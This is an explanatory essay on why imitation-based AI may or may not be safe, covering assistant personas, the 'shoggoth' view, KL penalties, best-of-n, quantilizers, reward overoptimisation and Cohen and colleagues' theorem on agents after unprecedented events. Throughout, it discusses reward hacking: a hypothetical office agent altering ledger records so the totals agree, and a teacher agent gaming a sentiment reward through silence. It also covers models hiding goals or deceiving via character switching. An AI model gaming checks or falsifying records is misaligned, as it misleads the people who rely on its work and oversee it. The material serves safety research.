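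Adding these documents also worked better than removing documents about AI. One likely reason is that the filtered data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high, while many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Developers can add such documents in the last 1% of the base model's training and still get much of the benefit. Adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

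These were small models answering two-choice questions, and none used tools or went through reinforcement learning. A model can also choose the answer a good AI would give and still act differently when it has a task to finish. In a separate experiment, the curated pre-training data did not protect models against emergent misalignment. In terms of conditioning, curating the data gives the good character more weight at the start, but enough later evidence can outweigh it.

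Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, and report that Anthropic has already trained on such material. They think these stories are especially useful for teaching traits that are rare in people and in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off or working alongside many copies of oneself.

This is a sensible remedy, but it changes what imitation can guarantee. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitators relies on what people have and haven't done throughout history. An ideal AI character that developers invented has no such history, because its good behaviour exists only in documents that people, or more often other language models, wrote for the purpose. No one has seen what the character would do in a situation the documents leave out.

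### Text written by AI

A model can learn from AI-written text even if its developers don't deliberately add any. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the web pages in its July 2026 sample that were published after ChatGPT's release. Among pages of all ages, the proportion was about 10%, according to The Next Web (2026). The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pre-training.

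The figure of one third is uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages aren't a random sample. But using a different method, researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive estimated that by mid-2025 about 35% of newly published websites were at least partly AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

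Developers filter web pages and add books, code and synthetic documents, so neither figure gives the proportion of AI text in a particular model's training data. Filtering may lower that proportion, because AI text is unevenly spread. About 10% of pages on .com addresses showed signs of it, compared with roughly 1% on .edu and .gov. But text written by an AI is harder to remove than text about AI, which a keyword list can often identify.

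AI-written text doesn't obviously make a model more dangerous. Most of it is probably harmless, and a corpus full of polite chatbot prose might even make hostile characters less likely. But a new model can copy the mistakes in this text as well as its politeness, including mistakes that people don't make, just as it can from recordings of another AI agent at work. Marks and colleagues also note that descriptions of earlier chatbots seem to influence how current ones behave. The office agent may therefore be partly imitating what earlier AI bookkeepers did when accounts wouldn't balance.

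### Whether the persona is the whole agent

If the Assistant's character fully explained an agent's behaviour, developers could make the agent safe by giving that character good intentions and the skill to carry them out. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character explains all of it. They ask where the system's agency comes from, meaning its preferences about the future and its ability to act on them.

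The operating system view holds that all the agency belongs to the characters. The network simulates them but has no goals of its own, much as the laws of physics have no goals for the people they govern. At the other extreme, the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, holds that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. If so, it could stop playing the Assistant in an unusual enough situation, and studying the Assistant would not reveal this in advance.

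An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character the model plays. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the system deceives the user even though no character is lying.

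A router that switches between characters could cause similar trouble in the accounts. An agent rewarded whenever the totals agree might play a competent bookkeeper most of the time and a careless one whenever a proper check would reveal a gap. The careless bookkeeper does not intend to commit fraud, so a test for dishonest intentions in the character might find nothing, even though the switching helps the agent earn its reward.

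One experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means working out a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

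The pattern held across 50 versions of the prompt, which combined five tasks that Claude prefers with five that it tends to avoid and swapped the sides of the coin. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%. A system that only predicts text should do the same, because the Assistant's preferences don't affect how the user's coin lands.

The result counts against the strictest version of the operating system view, on which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor, but it doesn't show that there is a shoggoth. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters it plays, or post-training may have taught the model to continue stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues think all three explanations fit, and that the evidence so far gives little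 basis for choosing between the views.

Other behaviour looks more like plain prediction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. A network that always pursued its own goals would presumably show some sign of them outside conversations too, and usually there is none. Their absence is weak evidence against a goal that the network would pursue only in rare circumstances.

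There are also general reasons to expect that characters explain most of an assistant's behaviour. A base model can already simulate many kinds of people with many kinds of goals. Training can probably adapt one of them more easily than it can build a new agent from scratch. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Most post-training is also meant to produce behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show.

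Reinforcement learning can produce agents without starting from human characters, as it did with programs that taught themselves chess and Go. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could make assistants less like any character in the pre-training data. They did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, though this is only their impression.

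Some critics think that the choice between a mask and a monster behind it leaves out the most likely failure. Heavy training on tasks could gradually change the Assistant itself until it no longer resembles anyone in the training data. It might first come to regard a convenient phrase as honest, then a small falsehood that helps finish the job. If the office agent were rewarded every time the totals agreed, it might come to consider an account balanced even when it had altered a record to make them agree.

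## Rewarding an imitator while keeping it close to its starting point

Rewarding the office agent whenever the totals agree also rewards it for altering a record to make them agree, whichever character it is playing. The usual precaution is a KL penalty for departing from the base policy, though not all developers still use it. How well the penalty protects depends heavily on its weight, and a low weight can leave the agent altering records almost every time. This is true even if the base policy is exactly as safe as the people it copies, which a learned policy may not be.

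### The objective and its solution

For an episode $x$ with reward $r(x)$, training with the penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[r(x)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{base}),$$

where λ, the β of the earlier formula, is the price of one nat in units of reward. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\text{base}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \text{base}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}.$$

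To see why, write out both terms of the objective and collect the logarithms, which gives

$$\lambda \ln Z - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The second term is at most zero, and equals zero only when the agent follows $\pi^*$.

Suppose that when the accounts don't balance, the base policy reports the gap 90% of the time, asks a colleague 9.9% of the time and alters a record 0.1% of the time. After a report, someone finds the missing invoice in time about half the time, so reporting earns an average reward of 0.5. Asking earns 0.4. Altering a record always makes the totals agree, so it earns 1.0. The formula then gives:

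| λ | Reporting | Asking | Altering | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.2% | under 0.001 nats |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 3.4% | 13.7% | 0.57 nats |
| 0.05 | 3.9% | 0.1% | 96.0% | 6.5 nats |

The change is abrupt because λ appears in an exponent. Altering starts out 900 times less likely than reporting but earns 0.5 more, which multiplies its relative probability by $e^{0.5/\lambda}$. That factor is 148 when λ is 0.1 and 22,026 when λ is 0.05. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.074, so a developer who lowers λ to get more work out of the agent may have little warning before its behaviour changes completely.

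Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is optimal, and set the probability of "yes" to $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. (This requires rewards of zero or less, but subtracting a constant from every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.) The best policy is then the base policy conditioned on "yes". In the accounts example, the prior odds are 900 to 1 against altering relative to reporting. At a λ of 0.05, the reward counts as evidence of 22,026 to 1 for altering, so the final odds are about 24 to 1 in favour of altering. The arithmetic is the same as for inferring the author of a text, but here the evidence comes from an automatic check that can't tell a correctly balanced ledger from a falsified one.

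This interpretation also explains why models trained with the penalty still write fluently. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the output with the highest reward, or only the outputs tied for highest. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward. For example, a model rewarded for good stories would tell the best one every time. With the penalty, the model keeps much of the base policy's variety and natural style.

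However, natural text is not necessarily good text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while optimising for low ratings. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. The base policy could already write such text fluently, so staying close to it did not prevent the reward from selecting the worst text it could write. An office agent trained with the same penalty might similarly make false entries that are neat, plausible and in the right format.

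### What a safe base policy guarantees

If the base policy gives an action zero probability, the agent won't take that action, however large the reward. The solution multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. Cohen and colleagues note that the same holds for every policy with a finite KL divergence from the base policy, because giving any probability to an action that the base policy rules out makes the divergence infinite.

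Other measures of distance don't provide this protection. For example, a ceiling of 0.1 on the total variation distance would let the agent move ten percentage points of probability onto any action, including one the base policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a ceiling, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

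In practice, few acts have a probability of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so any command the agent could type has some chance of appearing. Real clerks also sometimes commit fraud. The guarantee therefore depends on how well a KL budget limits acts that are possible but very rare.

Let $q$ be the probability that the base policy commits some act during an episode, and $p$ the probability that the agent does. Sorting all episodes into two groups, those with the act and those without it, can only lower the KL divergence. A budget of $K$ nats therefore requires

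$$p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K.$$

Suppose the base policy commits the act once in a billion episodes and the agent commits it in half of them. The first term is $0.5 \ln(5 \times 10^8)$, or 10.02 nats, and the second is −0.35. The total is 9.67 nats, which is within a budget of 10. The budget allows the agent to commit the act in at most about 52% of episodes. An agent can reach that limit by sampling from the base policy's episodes that contain the act 52% of the time, and from its other episodes the rest of the time.

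Making the act rarer in the base policy helps little, because the limit on $p$ is roughly proportional to $1/\ln(1/q)$. If the base policy commits the act once in a billion billion episodes, a budget of 10 nats still allows the agent to commit it in about a quarter of them. Keeping the one-in-a-billion act below one in a million would take a budget of about 0.000006 nats, which is too small to let the agent shift an even choice from 50% to 50.2%.

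Ten nats is not an especially loose budget. Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats in experiments with 256-token conversations, where 10 nats averages only 0.04 per token. If closing the accounts takes 10,000 tokens, an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to the same total. They advise developers to consider the total divergence over an episode, because a small average per token can hide one very large departure.

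A penalty with a fixed weight λ for moving away from the imitator limits rare acts differently from a fixed cap on how far the agent can move. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the best policy under the penalty makes no act more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was under the imitator. With λ at 0.1, an act that the imitator takes one time in a billion stays below one in 45,000. With λ at 0.05, it can reach about one in three. This limit holds for the exact solution, which actual training only approximates. It also weakens as the range of possible rewards grows, which can happen when an agent collects rewards over a long task.

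### Choosing among the imitator's own attempts

Developers can use a reward without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the base policy makes $n$ separate attempts and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. (The office agent's attempts would have to run on copies of the accounts, so that discarded attempts don't make real payments.) Altering a record earns the highest reward, so the program keeps an attempt that does this whenever there is one. With the base policy above, the chance that the kept attempt alters a record is about 1% with 10 attempts, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

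For very rare acts, best-of-n gives a much better guarantee than a KL budget. The chosen attempt can contain the act only if at least one of the $n$ attempts does, so the act's probability is at most $nq$. With 1,000 attempts, the one-in-a-billion act has at most a one-in-a-million chance.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most

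$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Researchers had often used this formula as if it were exact, but it can greatly overstate the divergence. If the base policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is, yet the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 attempts. Another policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats could commit the one-in-a-billion act in nearly a third of episodes. Two policies can therefore have the same KL divergence while one is about 300,000 times as likely as the other to do something terrible.

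The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop, has this kind of limit built into its design. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility, which here means expected reward. It then chooses at random from the top fraction $f$ of the base distribution. No action becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

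$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{f}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If an ordinary clerk's closing causes an average of £2 in unnoticed harm, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% causes an average of at most £20. The bound doesn't depend on anyone being able to measure the harm, so it covers harms that the designers never thought of. Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those with this kind of limit on harm. In the accounts example, the top 10% consists of the 0.1% of cases in which the base policy alters a record and another 9.9% in which it reports the gap. The quantilizer therefore alters records 1% of the time, whereas one that used only the top 0.1% would alter them every time.

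The guarantee is useful only if the base policy rarely causes serious harm. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to expect this: someone writing a reward may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. This argument would cover a clerk's habitual errors, but it is less convincing for harm that people often cause without noticing.

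Quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose that falsifying the accounts takes five steps, and that the base policy has a one-in-ten chance of taking each step once it has taken the ones before. It completes all five once in 100,000 closings. A 10% quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take all five every time, while one that chooses among complete closings would do so at most once in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

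### Optimising an imperfect reward

Developers usually discover flaws in a reward only after training, unlike the obvious flaw in the accounts example. These flaws can come from human judgment as well as from automatic checks. In its 2019 work, OpenAI also trained a model to summarise news articles using 60,000 human comparisons. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they could work quickly by choosing whichever summary copied from the article. They even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person, although the researchers disagreed. The copied summaries were accurate in 29 of the 30 cases the researchers checked.

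To measure how such flaws grow under optimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised language models against those proxies. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

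$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks when $d$ is $a/2b$ and then declines. Gao and colleagues first chose this curve using up to 1,000 attempts, then checked that it still held with 60,000, at about 10 nats.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved the gold reward. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward obtainable at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved to a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so they advised against using KL to compare the two methods.

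Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, for these methods, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how often the model's responses beat human-written ones.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the base policy's choices don't depend on quality. If a policy learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within $K$ nats of the base policy, its average improvement is at most

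$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit comes from the budget, since reaching further into the upper tail of the bell curve requires a larger departure from the base policy. The second comes from the data, since a set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ different responses and provides no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among the ones compared. Even if every response were relevant, 300,000 comparisons would support a budget of only about 13 nats, and ten times as many would add 2.3 nats.

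Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This gives developers a reason to increase the KL budget very slowly as they collect more preferences. But the rule concerns average quality, and a policy could improve on average while taking rare, disastrous actions more often.

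How well a KL penalty works also depends on how often the reward is wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as an output's true value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. When the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy.

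For example, suppose the base policy's chance of getting a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for any $t$ above 1. It then gets a reward above a million once in a trillion episodes. An agent that does so once in 200,000 episodes raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.00007 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

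Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, they prove only that the agent's true usefulness can end up no better than the base policy's, not that the agent must become dangerous. They also prove, more reassuringly, that if the error and the true value are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as the penalty for divergence is lowered towards zero.

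Tests of two open reward models found scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for text that would get an extreme score from one of these models had little success. If 1% of responses used the best text from that search, the average reward would rise by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model. But the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of true quality, so the reassuring theorem about light tails may not apply. Future rewards could also have heavier tails. For instance, an office agent rewarded for the amount of money it reconciles could gain more from one enormous false entry than from years of honest work.

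A bounded reward, such as an automatic check that awards only 0 or 1, prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it doesn't make the office agent safe. Every reward in the table was between 0 and 1, and the agent still altered records 96% of the time when the penalty for moving away from its starting point was lowest.

### Penalising states instead of actions

The usual KL penalty compares the agent's choice at each step with what the base policy would have chosen in the same situation. Small differences can gradually lead the agent into situations that the base policy rarely reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program learns to give slightly less than the base policy would. Each dose looks nearly normal, but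 the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy usually meets. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. A program optimising average speed learned to stop cars on the entry ramps so that motorway traffic could move faster. Human drivers almost never do this, so observing normal traffic would not reveal that speed is a poor measure when cars are held on the ramps.

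Their remedy is to penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)} - 1,$$

which penalises large increases in rare events much more heavily. A ceiling of 4.6 nats on KL and a ceiling of 99 on chi-squared both allow something the base policy does 1% of the time to become certain. But the KL ceiling lets the one-in-a-billion act reach about 25%, while the chi-squared ceiling keeps it to about 0.03%.

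If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the two occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. No comparable guarantee exists for almost any penalty on actions alone. To use the bound, though, developers need to know how well the proxy correlates with a true reward that they can't observe directly.

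In the insulin simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599. The usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while the new chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47.6. Training on the true reward gave −43.4. The chi-squared penalty also did better than the KL penalty in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator and a small grid world. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer with only a proxy couldn't choose the strength this way.

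For a chatbot that writes one reply, penalising states is the same as penalising actions, because the reply is a single action and the episode ends there. The chi-squared penalty still did slightly better there than the KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between states and actions to matter once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools, as with the office agent.

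The occupancy measure is harder to work with than action probabilities, which a language model calculates anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the penalty. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a state for the office agent. If a state is all the text so far, almost every closing is unique, and the second network might learn to recognise the agent by its wording. If a state is the condition of the ledger, the penalty would apply to entries without an invoice, provided the program can check for one.

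## Why staying close to the imitator does not mean staying close to the human

A KL penalty keeps the office agent near the base policy. The company that runs the agent wants it to stay near an honest clerk, but the base policy is only a model of clerks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent can be far from the clerk in KL divergence even when the agent is close to the model and the model is close to the clerk. They also prove that training the model on more data barely helps.

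### The missing triangle inequality

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Under that rule, if the office is one kilometre from the station and the station is one kilometre from the bank, the office is at most two kilometres from the bank.

Suppose a clerk never alters a record, the model puts the chance at 0.001, and the agent behaves exactly like the model. Then

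$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model}) = \ln \tfrac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.001 \text{ nats}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{model}) = 0,$$

but KL(agent || human) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something that the clerk never does.

This agent's divergence from the clerk is infinite even though it alters only one record in a thousand. But a KL budget measured from the model can allow far more alterations. A budget of 7 nats permits an agent that alters the record every time, because that agent's divergence from the model is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the developers could measure divergence from the clerk instead, no finite budget would permit any alterations.

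The trouble in this example comes from the model's small error about the clerk. One might hope a good enough learner with enough data would remove such errors.

### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues therefore consider an ideal learner, a Bayesian imitator. It has a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and gives each one a weight, which is its probability given the evidence so far. Its prediction for the next action $a$ is the weighted average

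$$\xi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(a \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $\nu$ is a hypothesis and $w(\nu \mid h)$ is its weight.

An imitator that predicts human actions by taking a weighted average over hypotheses can be extremely accurate. Suppose one hypothesis is exactly right and starts with a weight of one in a billion. The imitator then never gives a sequence of human actions less than a billionth of its true probability, so the total KL(human || imitator) never exceeds ln 1,000,000,000, or about 20.7 nats, even over millions of decisions.

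Data can only separate hypotheses that predict different data. Suppose only two remain. One is that clerks never alter a record. The other is that they never alter one before January 2030 and always do afterwards. The second sounds absurd and has a weight of one in a million. Both hypotheses fit every closing before 2030 equally well, so a billion more such closings would not change the odds.

Suppose an agent starts altering records in January 2030. The imitator gave the first alteration a probability of one in a million, so that alteration adds 13.8 nats to the agent's divergence. It also refutes the first hypothesis, so the imitator then predicts an alteration at every later closing. Further alterations add nothing, and the total is 13.8 nats whether the agent alters one record or ten thousand.

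The same kind of update made a base model more likely to continue as a dishonest bookkeeper would after one bad entry. That entry was an accident, but training with a reward can actively select for such entries.

Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction to decide how much weight a hypothesis like the second one deserves. Ray Solomonoff developed this method in the 1960s as a formal version of Occam's razor. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the starting weight.

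The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A one followed by a thousand zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A thousand digits chosen by rolling dice almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits will produce them.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem concerns what an agent can do after an unprecedented event. An event is any set of histories that fit a description, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". It is unprecedented if no earlier point in the history fits the description. For the office agent, an unprecedented event could be the first closing of 2030 or the first invoice in a new currency.

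Let $U$ be the utility function, which scores the agent's whole history up to some final step. With rewards, it can simply be their sum. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an unprecedented event $E$ happens, then for any target $v$ below the best achievable expected score, there is a policy $\pi$ that scores above $v$ on average and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \quad \text{bits}.$$

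Here $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gives to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant, roughly the length of the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The divergence covers the entire rest of the agent's life, for whatever observations make it largest. (The 2024 preprint by Cohen and colleagues divides the sum by log 2. With natural logarithms that gives a valid but looser bound in nats, and the proof supports the one given here.)

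The proof constructs hypotheses like the one about January 2030. Call the sum on the right $\Delta$.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected score above $v$. It needs a description of the utility function. It also needs the number $v\,\xi(h)$ to know when to stop, because it can only calculate scores multiplied by the probability of the history.
2. Take any hypothesis about the clerk and write a modified version: "Until $E$ happens, follow the original hypothesis. After that, follow the policy that the search finds." The modification adds at most $\Delta$ bits, so the new hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
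3. Until $E$ happens, the original and the modified version make identical predictions. Bayes' rule changes both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same however much data the imitator sees.
4. Every hypothesis has a modified version, and the weights of all hypotheses add up to one. The modified versions together therefore have a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. Once $E$ has happened, they all predict the same high-scoring policy.
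5. The imitator must then give any sequence of later actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is never more than $\Delta$ bits, so its average, which is the KL divergence, can't be more than that either.

Suppose, for illustration, that the modification takes 200 bits, the size of 25 characters of plain text. A real search program might well be longer. Although the modified hypotheses would have a combined weight of only about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, switching to the high-scoring policy adds at most 200 bits, or 139 nats, to the agent's divergence. That averages 0.00014 nats per token over a million later tokens, and a thousandth of that over a billion.

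A budget well below 139 nats makes the switch less frequent but doesn't prevent it. An agent that switches 7% of the time and otherwise keeps imitating stays within a budget of 10 nats.

A penalty with a fixed weight λ has a related problem. When λ is 0.05, a divergence of 139 nats subtracts 6.9 units of reward. In the earlier example, altering a record earned 0.5 more than reporting the gap, so the extra reward from switching would exceed the penalty after 14 closings. This assumes that training adds up the reward over many closings in one long episode. If each closing is a separate episode that starts with a blank history, the penalty applies every time, and switching is not worthwhile.

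The event also doesn't have to come early. If the agent's task isn't urgent, it can imitate the base policy perfectly until something unprecedented happens. Perfect imitation adds nothing to the divergence, so the agent still has its whole budget then.

### Why more data barely helps

The number of recorded human actions doesn't appear in the bound, but more data can still help. As the data comes to include more of the simple events, those that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's last month of life with the simplest one in their second month. The adult still meets new things, but they take more words to describe.

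They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. It is eventually smaller than the logarithm of the elapsed time, the logarithm of that logarithm, and so on.

The proof treats reaching step $T$ as an event. This event happens exactly once in any environment and is about as complex as the number $T$. However many steps have passed, some later step number has a very short description, such as $10^{10^{10}}$.

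No agent will run for that many steps, so the proposition is less alarming than it seems. However, reaching a particular step in the near future is also a fairly simple event, because writing the step number takes only about $\log_2 T$ bits, which is about 40 bits after a trillion steps and 50 after a thousand trillion. The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ can grow by a similar amount, because the probability of a longer history has a larger exponent. Collecting a thousand times as much data would therefore raise the bound by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

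Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They conclude that developers who need a base policy for a goal-directed agent should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation, and they propose an imitator that asks for help when unsure.

Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem, and total variation distance makes it worse. Suppose the base policy is a perfect copy of a clerk who reports the gap 90% of the time, asks a colleague 10% of the time and never alters a record. With the earlier rewards of 0.5 for reporting, 0.4 for asking and 1.0 for altering, the highest-reward policy within a total variation distance of 0.1 never asks a colleague and instead alters records in 10% of closings. No KL budget would allow this.

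This happens because moving a percentage point of probability adds the same amount to the total variation distance whichever action receives it. If a policy has made a second-best action more likely than it was under the base policy, shifting a little of that increase to the best action raises the reward without increasing the distance. So only reward-maximising actions gain probability under such a ceiling.

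### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines, while Mixtral still wrote the student's and also served as the base policy. Each time the student replied, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The episode ended at 256 tokens.

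How pleased a student sounds is a typical proxy reward for good teaching. In most ordinary conversations, a student who sounds pleased probably has a decent teacher, but nobody wants a teacher who does whatever makes the student sound most pleased.

The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a setting that worked. A low penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and with a penalty high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned much. They therefore designed a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

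With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5. A cheerful reply could earn up to twice as much, but empty exchanges used fewer tokens, so the agent could fit many of them into one episode. It also switched from double to single spacing to make room for more.

Most of the divergence occurred in the first few exchanges. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the silence added very little divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction but with only moderate success. It could not change the spacing or ensure that the replies were empty.

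GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. It also rated the original transcripts more complex or unpredictable in 71% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 96% of those with the 20-nat agent. Automatic judges from that period are not very reliable, but it is clear from the transcripts that the teacher has stopped teaching.

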